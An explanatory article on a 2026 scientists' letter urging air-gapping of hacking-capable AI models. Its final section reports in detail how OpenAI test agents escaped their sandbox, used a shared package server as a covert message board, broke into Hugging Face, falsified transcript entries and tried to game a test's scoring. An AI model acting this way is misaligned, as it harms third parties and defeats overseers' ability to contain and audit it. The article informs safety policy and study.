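# The October 2026 scientists' letter on air-gapping AI models that can hack

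## AI models that can hack and the test environments meant to hold them

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. They ask organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattacks to keep those models disconnected from the internet by default. They also call for an international body to set containment standards and record containment failures.

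The models concerned are large language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Such a model consists of numerical weights arranged in layers, as the security engineer Eric Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then train it further on a smaller set of examples suited to its intended use. Ordinary software has bugs, but it mostly does what its developers specify. Nobody writes rules for a model's behaviour, and its response to a new input is much harder to predict, even when the input closely resembles the training material. The same prompt given twice can produce two different answers.

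### Agents and cyber-capable models

A chatbot by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a command line, and carries out many steps on its own. A program that Rescorla calls the agent wrapper sits between the user and the model. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools with descriptions. If the task requires a tool, the model replies with a structured message that names it. The wrapper runs the tool and passes the result back to the model without notifying the user, and the exchange repeats until the model returns a final answer.

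Rescorla gives the example of an agent that books meetings using one tool to look up when two colleagues are free and another to create the invitation. The loop is the same when the tool is a command line, but the model can then run any command the user could run on that computer. Because each tool comes with its own description, a developer can add tools without retraining the model. What the finished system can do depends on the model's abilities and its tools.

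The signatories write of "cyber-capable AI models" without defining the term. In practice it means models that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little or no human help. Exploiting a weakness means using a flaw in a program to gain access or control. An attack on a whole organisation involves many such steps. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the large AI developers, described the usual stages in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives: reconnaissance, exploitation, "lateral movement" from one machine to the next, and the removal of data. He stressed that the models with the strongest hacking skills are general-purpose models. Because developers did not build them as hacking tools, it is difficult to say exactly which models count as cyber-capable.

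The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows most clearly how far AI models' hacking skill has advanced. The institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It does much of this testing on cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain of attack steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended company network. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without human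 help in every completed run.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a simulated network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the unrestricted model can do to a network no one is defending, but much weaker evidence of what a customer could do to a well-defended company with the public version. Still, at about $50 a run, an attacker with the unrestricted model could afford many failed attempts.

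A range gives a pass or a fail, so AISI measures the pace of change with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes under a fixed limit on how much text it could process per task. AISI says this limit makes the results understate what frontier models can do. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased nearly sixfold each year. AISI calls the fitted curve an imperfect model and does not offer it as a forecast.

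Specialists disagree about whether this was a break with the past. Meserole told Congress that it was not, pointing out that in the summer of 2024 an agent in a challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA had already found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. A year later, researchers at Berkeley used the models then available to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20. By December 2026, after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026). These views conflict less than they appear to, because an ability that doubles every few months can stay on trend and still, within a year, outgrow precautions designed for its earlier level.

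### Why developers let models attack things

Developers and government testers give models hacking tasks to find out how dangerous a model is before its public release. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role in the same way, and one of the questions it lists is whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks. To answer such questions, the institute has deliberately loosened the usual restrictions during tests by letting agents reach the open internet and turning off some of the safety filters.

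Testers switch off the filters because a filter that blocks a request also hides what the model would have done with it, and they want to measure the underlying ability. Filters also fail. Rescorla judges them modestly effective for models that a company hosts on its own servers. They offer less protection with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a sophisticated user can get unconstrained behaviour from them. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it warned that this did not predict whether they would match the frontier's most recent jumps. A test without filters therefore gives some indication of which abilities may be widely available soon.

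Developers run similar tests themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed the company's Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

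These tests quickly become less useful as models improve. Meserole told the subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks are close to saturation, which means that many models score too highly for the results to show further improvement. He wants harder evaluations built around realistic threats. But the more a test resembles an attack on a live network, the more connections and tools the agent needs. AISI's ranges are simulations and give up some of that realism. AISI notes that they lack the active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts that a well-protected network would have.

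Training is another reason to give models this kind of access. To improve a model at programming or security work, developers have it attempt many tasks in a working computer environment, score the results automatically, and adjust its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Most of these tasks require outside software. Modern programs will not run without the packages they depend on, which are ready-made pieces of software that programmers normally download from public collections on the internet. Security exercises also require scanners, debugging tools, and a vulnerable program to practise on. Engineers can install all this beforehand or open a route for the agent to fetch what it needs.

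Hacking skill is also useful for defence, because an agent that can find a flaw for an intruder can find the same flaw for the people who maintain the software. Meserole thinks one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks is to give defenders these abilities first. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give selected security professionals access to advanced cyber capabilities. Training models to be bad at hacking would also make them less useful for fixing software.

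### How a sandbox works

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program or agent inside it can reach. Meserole divides an agent into four layers that need protection: the model, the "harness" around it (the wrapper described above), the execution environment, and the external tools. The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict. But engineers can impose fixed rules on the execution environment and on access to tools, and a sandbox consists mostly of such rules, which hold whatever the model does.

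A sandbox starts with an isolated machine, usually a virtual machine (a complete computer imitated in software) or a container (a walled-off compartment within a larger computer's operating system). The agent's commands run there, and engineers can delete the machine when the task ends. The model's weights generally sit elsewhere, on servers with specialised chips, and the wrapper carries messages between the two. The sandbox therefore confines the effects of the model's actions.

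A machine with no connection to the outside has an air gap, or is "airgapped" in the letter's wording. Many tasks need something from outside, so engineers often permit a narrow route instead. An intermediary server may relay requests only to a short list of approved addresses, or the agent may fetch its packages from an internal copy of a public collection. Each route relies on software to enforce the limit correctly.

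The agent also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it log in to services. A well-designed sandbox contains only credentials that give access to what the task requires and that expire soon afterwards. A credential with broader access weakens the isolation even if the agent can't break out of the sandbox, because a system that accepts it would normally treat the agent as an authorized user. Meserole makes a related point about what he calls agent scope. An attacker is more likely to reach private data when a single agent can access that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Separating the three lowers the risk but makes the agent less useful.

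Monitoring covers what the other measures miss. The system logs the agent's commands and network traffic, and software or staff check the logs for activity unrelated to the task. Monitoring alone does not block anything, so its value depends on how soon somebody notices an alert and whether that person can stop the run.

Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage it can do. Engineers took the same approach to untrusted programs long before language models existed. A cyber-capable model poses an unusual problem for this approach because the sandbox is made of software, and the developers are testing or training the model's ability to find flaws in software.

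### Containment failure, misuse and alignment

Containment is the set of technical and organisational measures that keep a model's actions inside permitted limits. A containment failure occurs when a model acts on systems outside those limits, even if it causes no damage and needed no ingenuity to escape. For example, containment has failed if an engineer leaves a connection open by mistake and an agent uses it to reach a stranger's server.

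Misuse is a different problem, in which a person directs a model at a victim and the model does what its user wants. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents in this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) also separates the two problems, with one category for people who use AI to mount sophisticated cyberattacks and another for threats from a model's own advanced autonomous behaviour. The distinction matters for safeguards because checks on customers and filters on their requests can catch some misuse, but help little when the request was legitimate, such as an instruction to complete a security exercise.

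Some cases fall in between. In a technique known as prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that an agent will read, to make the agent do things its user never asked for. Rescorla notes that specialists usually use the term "AI safety" when a model misbehaves on ordinary input and "AI security" when it misbehaves on input crafted to cause trouble, but he concedes that the line can blur.

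Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour and goals match what its developers intend. Training rewards results, and a model can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't intend. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, AIs "have long been observed 'cheating' to complete tasks." A chatbot may cheat by giving a wrong answer that looks right, but an agent that can hack may do it by breaking into someone else's computer.

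Testers can measure alignment separately from ability. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model would go beyond the permitted targets when asked only to complete a cyber evaluation. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on. Language models simulated the entire scenario, so no action touched a real system. The testers also turned off the filters that would normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. These rates may not carry over to real networks, because the simulation is only a rough copy of one. But Zero Energy measured whether a model can break into a network when told to, while in this test the same model attacked targets that nobody had given it.

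The open letter's signatories believe that better alignment and stronger sandboxes are both necessary. For models with internet access, they want developers to weigh the range of permitted actions against "our currently limited ability to predict" whether those actions will lead to a security failure.

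## The letter of 13 October 2026: its text, authors and signatories

The letter has two paragraphs of argument and three recommendations, fewer than 400 words in all. The scientists name no company, describe no incident in detail and cite no research. Several news reports credited the signatories with positions that are not in the text.

### The two opening paragraphs

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* begins with security failures, disclosed by several organisations, in which AI models got past weak sandboxes and compromised other organisations' systems. The signatories say these failures can be seen as evidence that alignment is important, because developers would have foreseen the behaviour of a more predictable model, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes and procedures would have prevented. They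 do not choose between these views, so a security researcher who sees plain negligence can sign alongside an AI researcher who worries about misaligned goals. As a result, the letter also gives no guidance on priorities, such as how a company with limited staff should divide them between alignment and containment.

At the end of the opening paragraph, the scientists predict that without immediate changes in how organisations develop and deploy AI, such incidents will continue, and future ones "will be far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure." They neither hedge this prediction nor give reasons for it. After a summer of disclosures, more incidents were very likely, but heavier damage is less certain. AISI's measurements support the assumption that models will get better at hacking, but the harm an escaped agent does also depends on which systems it reaches and how well they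 are defended.

In the next paragraph, the scientists ask developers for strong sandboxing of cyber-capable models "in the short term", including airgapping. For internet-connected models in general, they ask only that developers balance what a model is allowed to do against how predictable it is. An agent that can only read a fixed list of web pages does not need to be as predictable as one with a command line and an open connection. The scientists expect developers to get this balance wrong sometimes, and they want more openness about containment failures so that others can learn from them. They call finding the balance "a significant challenge" that the AI and security communities will have to work on together.

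The two groups overlap because the best hacking models are general-purpose. The assistant an office worker uses to search the web may also be cyber-capable. The letter's literal wording would put such an assistant under the stricter rule, but the signatories do not discuss this case.

### The three recommendations

In two sentences on containment, the scientists recommend that organisations "developing, deploying, and testing" cyber-capable models immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and "initially default to airgapping" the models. In security engineering, assurance means the evidence that a system does what its designers claim, which may come from testing, outside review or mathematical proof. A high-assurance containment system therefore needs more evidence than a record of not having failed yet. The scientists do not specify how much more, or who should judge it.

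The words "initially" and "default" soften the demand for an air gap, because they imply that it is temporary and allows exceptions. The recommendation contains no criteria for granting an exception or ending the measure. The scientists also ask for standards for containment methods that would allow a model some internet access, so they probably see the air gap as a stopgap until specialists have agreed on safer ways to connect these models. A company can disconnect a model in a day, but a new international body could need years to write its standards. Until then, each company would decide for itself when the initial period is over.

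The word "deploying" has the largest consequences because it extends the recommendation from laboratories to products. A company could try to comply in two ways. It could take the model off the internet, which would end its online service. Or it could keep answering customers' questions but deny the model's agents any outside connection, so that the model could write text but could not browse or log in anywhere. Only the first would create an air gap in the usual engineering sense. It would also mean withdrawing the leading commercial models from sale, and it seems unlikely that the signatories would have made so large a demand with a single word. They may have mainly meant the machines on which agents act, but the text doesn't make this clear.

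The word "testing" extends the recommendation beyond developers to government bodies such as AISI and to university groups that experiment with hacking agents, possibly including some of the signatories' own. The scientists do not mention open-weight models. An organisation that downloads and runs one is deploying it, so the recommendation applies, but an air gap at the original developer does not contain the downloaded copies.

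In the longer term, the scientists want an international body to standardise best practices "for the public good". These would cover alignment and containment methods that give models more access than an air gap does. The body would also "record and track containment failures." The proposal does not specify whether a treaty, a standards organisation or the companies themselves should create it. It mentions governments only as parties to consult, alongside AI and cybersecurity experts. It does not give the body any power to inspect laboratories, license models or fine companies.

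The remaining recommendation concerns reporting, and here the scientists use "must" instead of "should". Organisations would have to report security incidents involving containment failure to the new body, which would need to make them public "eventually". This would leave time to repair a flaw before criminals can read about it, but the scientists set no maximum delay. They also don't specify who has to report. It could be the developer whose model got out, the tester who ran the experiment, or the owner of the system that the model entered, and sometimes only one of them will know what happened. The scope is also slightly unclear, because the body would record "containment failures" but the duty to report covers "security incidents involving containment failure". An agent that reached the open internet and touched nothing of value might belong in the record without anyone having a duty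 to report it.

None of the three recommendations sets a threshold for what counts as cyber-capable, names an authority to enforce it or gives any timing beyond "immediately". Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because four hundred people rarely agree on details and any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. But the omissions also make the letter easy to endorse, since a company could welcome all of it and then claim that its own model does not qualify or that its initial period has already ended.

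### How press reports differ from the text

The most widely repeated account of the letter, Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), reports that the researchers argue that voluntary industry commitments are not enough and that models should be "subject to independent oversight". The letter's argument and recommendations make neither point, and the words "voluntary", "commitment", "independent" and "oversight" do not appear in them.

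News.at's *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen* (2026), a report by the Austrian press agency APA, also says the scientists demand an independent review of new models and a binding obligation on organisations to adopt the containment measures. It adds that they reject voluntary pledges of the kind President Trump had agreed with technology companies. APA counted only about 300 experts from 27 countries, which suggests that it worked from material that circulated before the list of signatories was complete. The two agencies give different figures but make the same two additions, so they may well have drawn on a press release or on conversations with signatories. The letter's web page directs journalists to a list of media contacts. APA could also have taken the points from an early Reuters dispatch. Neither agency attributes them to a named person.

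The origin matters because signatories approve only the letter's text. Some surely think that voluntary commitments are too weak, and a demand for compulsory reporting points in that direction. But anyone who cites the letter as a rejection of the White House accord, the voluntary commitments that large AI companies signed in September, is relying on the agencies' summaries. Such a claim can grow as outlets repeat it. Reuters mentioned the accord as background, in its own voice. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), which closely resembles the Reuters account, said that the letter itself "referred to" the companies' commitments.

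Other outlets changed the terms of the air gap. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, wrote that the scientists wanted AI systems airgapped "until they're proven safe", and the news agency dpa-AFX used nearly the same phrase in the headline of *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026). Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, wrote "by default", which is much closer to the letter's terms. Requiring proof of safety would place the whole burden of proof on the developer. It would also amount to a ban with no foreseeable end, since the signatories themselves describe the ability to predict models' behaviour as limited. Their proposal would allow a developer to connect a model whose safety nobody has proved, provided that the containment around it is good enough.

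Press reports also made smaller changes in the same direction. Reuters described a registry of "significant" incidents, a qualification that the scientists do not make. The headline on its report has the body "enforce" standards, and the Canadian technology site BetaKit called the body a "regulator", but the scientists give it no enforcement powers. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*, a report by the Spanish agency EFE, says that organisations should isolate their models completely, and leaves out the qualifiers "initially" and "default". EFE also reported the charge of irresponsible security practice without the alternative explanation, which concerns alignment.

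Other journalists stayed close to the letter's wording. Europa Press' *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026) kept alignment and sandboxing together, as the signatories did. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), a Canadian Press report that appeared at 6:29 a.m. on the day of publication, quoted several sentences and included none of the additions.

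### Who drafted it and who signed

David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, was the only person to describe the drafting in public. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Lie and his colleagues were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing". They talked to people in both the AI and security communities, then wrote the letter in the hope of improving the situation, he said. Lie did not name the other drafters. The letter's text fits his account, since it gives two explanations side by side and calls for the two communities to work together.

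Reports differ on the number of signatories, probably because the list was still growing while journalists were writing about it. Reuters reported around 400 scientists from 34 countries, Europa Press counted 415 names a day later, and EFE gave 420 from more than thirty countries, which matches the number on the letter's own page. Nichols counted nearly 70 Canadians, about one signatory in six. That is a very large share for a country of Canada's size, probably partly because the letter originated in Toronto.

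The list is alphabetical, and its first 119 names, from Nael Abu-Ghazaleh to Joshua Garcia, give a rough picture of the whole. All of them have the title of professor or doctor. They work in 26 countries, with 41 in the United States, 14 in Canada and 9 in the United Kingdom. Europe, including the United Kingdom, has 54, one fewer than the United States and Canada combined. Seven work in Asia, Australia or New Zealand, three in South America and none in Africa. Carnegie Mellon University, long a centre of security research, has seven, more than any other institution.

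Computer security is as prominent among them as AI. Dan Boneh of Stanford is one of the best-known living cryptographers. Srini Devadas of MIT designs secure processors, Herbert Bos of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam studies attacks on operating systems and hardware, and David Basin of ETH Zurich works on proving mathematically that security protocols do what they should. Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon studies how ordinary people cope with security and privacy tools. Ron Deibert heads the Citizen Lab in Toronto, which investigates the use of spyware against journalists and dissidents. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari was among the first to show how small changes to an input can fool a machine-learning system.

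The same part of the list includes the AI researchers Bengio, Yejin Choi of Stanford, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and Yarin Gal of Oxford. EFE also names Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. A few signatories come from other fields, including the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik, the legal scholar Paul De Hert and the philosopher David Danks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

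The security researchers who signed the letter give it an authority that earlier warnings from AI scientists lacked. They build systems to contain hostile software, so they are judging work in their own field when they call the existing sandboxes insufficient. Their signatures lend less support to the forecast about critical infrastructure, which depends on how AI develops as well as on how secure the targets are.

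None of the 119 gives an AI developer as an employer. Nearly all are at universities or public research institutes. One exception is Dan Bogdanov, who lists the Estonian security company Cybernetica beside the Estonian Academy of Sciences. An academic address does not rule out past or present ties to industry, and Hinton himself spent a decade at Google. Staff at AI companies do sign public letters. In July 2026, 1,134 people, all working at companies building frontier models, signed an appeal about automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The absence of such staff from this part of the October list makes the signatories more independent of the companies they criticise. It also means that few if any of the people who run the test environments,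 and who know best how an air gap would hinder their work, have signed the proposal.

Several signatories have close links to government. BNN Bloomberg names Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who jointly lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor whom Canada's prime minister had recently appointed to an advisory council on AI.

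Only one of the 119 signatories works in China, Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. An alphabetical sample is a poor guide to how many Chinese scientists signed, because some of the most common Chinese family names, such as Li, Wang and Zhang, come later. Still, one in 119 is very few for a country with so many AI researchers. An international body would need Chinese participation for its standards to apply to all the leading developers, and this part of the list gives little sign that Chinese scientists are pressing for it.

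### Earlier letters signed by Hinton and Bengio

Both men had signed public warnings before, most of them about larger and more distant dangers. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reproduces, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its only recommendation is to make that risk a global priority. Bengio and Russell also supported the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development.

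A letter of September 2024 came closer to the proposals of 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that its signatories warned of catastrophe if people lost control of AI systems or used them maliciously, and that they encouraged countries to set up authorities able to respond to AI incidents. They also proposed global funds for independent research into technical checks on AI. One prominent signatory was Andrew Yao from China, who, like Hinton and Bengio, had won the Turing Award. Fortune described him as the mentor of some of the country's most successful technology entrepreneurs. The idea of official bodies that deal with AI incidents was therefore at least two years old when Lie and his colleagues took it up, and by then there were real incidents to report. They added an international record, a duty to report and eventual publication.

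In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence, which Fortune (2025) defined as a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. Celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders also signed. The ban would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The 2026 letter does not ask anyone to stop developing AI and has no comparable condition, though some journalists read "until proven safe" into it.

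The October 2026 letter is more specific mainly because it deals with models that already exist and failures that have already happened. An outsider with access to the building can check whether a machine has a network connection, but not whether a company has made extinction a global priority. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August 2026 letter on cyberattacks in which AI developers and other companies called on every organisation to strengthen its own defences. The scientists instead put the first duty on those who build, run and test the models.

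## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The signatories do not name the failures that prompted their letter, but the best documented one took place in July 2026. During a hacking test, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. They also broke into part of OpenAI's research network.

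Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, together with a much longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned.

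The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and worked from data that the company supplied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say a note marks any removal that was important to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is almost the only source for the earlier warnings and for how its staff reacted to them.

### The test and the one permitted network path

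The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof that the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, as is common in such tests.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach one internal server, which ran a commercial program called Artifactory and kept copies of public software packages. The server could go online to fetch packages it did not have. The agents found flaws in this path, some previously unknown, and used them to reach the internet. Because the agents all shared the server, they could also leave notes on it for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

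According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

### Warnings from April to early July

OpenAI's technical report traces the activity back to 20 April, when agents wrote a file to the package server. The first episodes it describes in detail occurred during training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not open. It tried to reach them through the package server and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a protein database it lacked. The next day, other agents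 found such notes and began adding their own.

By 26 May, agents had reached the open internet, partly by using tips from this improvised message board. An air gap that OpenAI applied only during hacking tests would not have covered these training runs. The letter's recommendation applies to a model whatever its task, so it would have covered them if the model counted as cyber-capable.

Also on 26 May, agents that were allowed to use the web through a filtered service created a repository on Hugging Face. They logged in to other people's accounts with access tokens (digital keys) that the users had accidentally made public. This happened more than six weeks before the July attack, and OpenAI found no evidence that the two were connected.

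Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. The company did not stop either. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

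Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator control. It switched the server off and revoked the agents' credentials. It then closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. The technical report dates the rebuild to 6 July, but the timeline in the blog post dates it to 8 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed at this point that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which drew on a talk the company gave in August at the Black Hat security conference.

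OpenAI explains the restart by saying that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. That is hard to excuse, because OpenAI's own chronology shows that a research team had seen the board in late May and the company's responders had seen it on 27 June, a week before the outage. This information did not reach the people who decided whether to continue. They repaired particular flaws in a server without asking why agents kept looking for them, and then gave a new batch of agents the same kind of access.

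### The break-in, 8 to 13 July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round. According to its log, some of them reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours earlier.

Late that evening, an agent that had failed to solve its task set up a new message board, using a different method from the one OpenAI had blocked. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They adopted names, divided up the work and passed on files. When one agent was running out of computing allowance, it handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger allowance. The new agent then began assigning work to hundreds of others.

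On 9 July agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a more convenient base on the open internet. Modal has said its own platform was not compromised. On 10 July an agent found exposed Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 of these tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked.

In the early hours of Saturday 11 July, an agent used this access and a flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing to make the company's servers reveal internal credentials. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands there. Hundreds of them stopped what they were doing to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this phase took part, although many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and some disrupted the transfer of private data.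 In under 13 hours, the group went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of computers managed as one system).

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. The remaining agents copied source code and kept collecting credentials during the night of 12 to 13 July. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion, locked them out on the 13th, but by then the attack had already lost most of its strength for reasons nobody has explained.

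Hugging Face's detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the compromise. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters rejected the material because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

### Why the agents chose Hugging Face

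OpenAI says the agents broke in because they were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 probably have no solution, because the specified vulnerability can't be used to reach the flag. The agents rarely gave up. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents looked for solutions on the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets used to test AI models, might have them.

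Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked and how to fool it. At least one coordinator also hoped to find a route to the machines that ran the test, and it lost interest when there was none.

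OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make this check, so the agents could have handed in their calculated flags and received full marks. OpenAI agrees that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis, and the common summary that the agents were looking for the answers to a test is roughly right. But the difference matters in practice because better protection of the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack. Whether the main fault lay in the agents' goals or in the security around them is a separate dispute, which also applies to other companies' incidents.

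### Scale and damage

The figures come from different parties, each of which saw only part of the incident. Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 recorded events and then, in a technical report of 27 July, about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues supplied the message counts, and OpenAI supplied the figures for machines, code and secrets.

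| What | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board | about 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files they exchanged, 8 to 13 July | more than 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction | about 17,600 | Fortune |
| Hugging Face dataset workers (processing units) on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
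| Private Hugging Face code repositories they downloaded | 4 | OpenAI |
| Size of one private test dataset they downloaded | 731 MB | OpenAI |
| Secrets they read in OpenAI's own cloud systems | 956 | OpenAI |

Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, nearly twice as many as on any other day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Traffic on the message board peaked on the same day. The first count comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack and the second from a copy of OpenAI's server, so their agreement is good evidence that both are correct.

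The numbers of agents and messages are less certain. The outside team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could read only a small part. They had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the rest, although that model had taken part in the attack. The team caught it making errors and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The agents had also developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, in order to fool the scoring program. About 7% of the transcripts contain such falsified entries, though all those the team found were small, obvious trials. Anyone who investigates the next incident will still have to ask whether the agent's own log is reliable.

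Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and verified that its software packages were clean. OpenAI's later report lists much wider access, including credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, private network and source code. The agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also changed a private code repository and submitted the change as a draft, but it never went into use. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

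The known damage is therefore mostly a loss of secrecy and the work of rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. This is partly because the agents were not trying to cause harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every potentially destructive command it sent to the company's cloud systems used a mode that only simulates the result. Criminals with the same access could have deleted data or held it to ransom.

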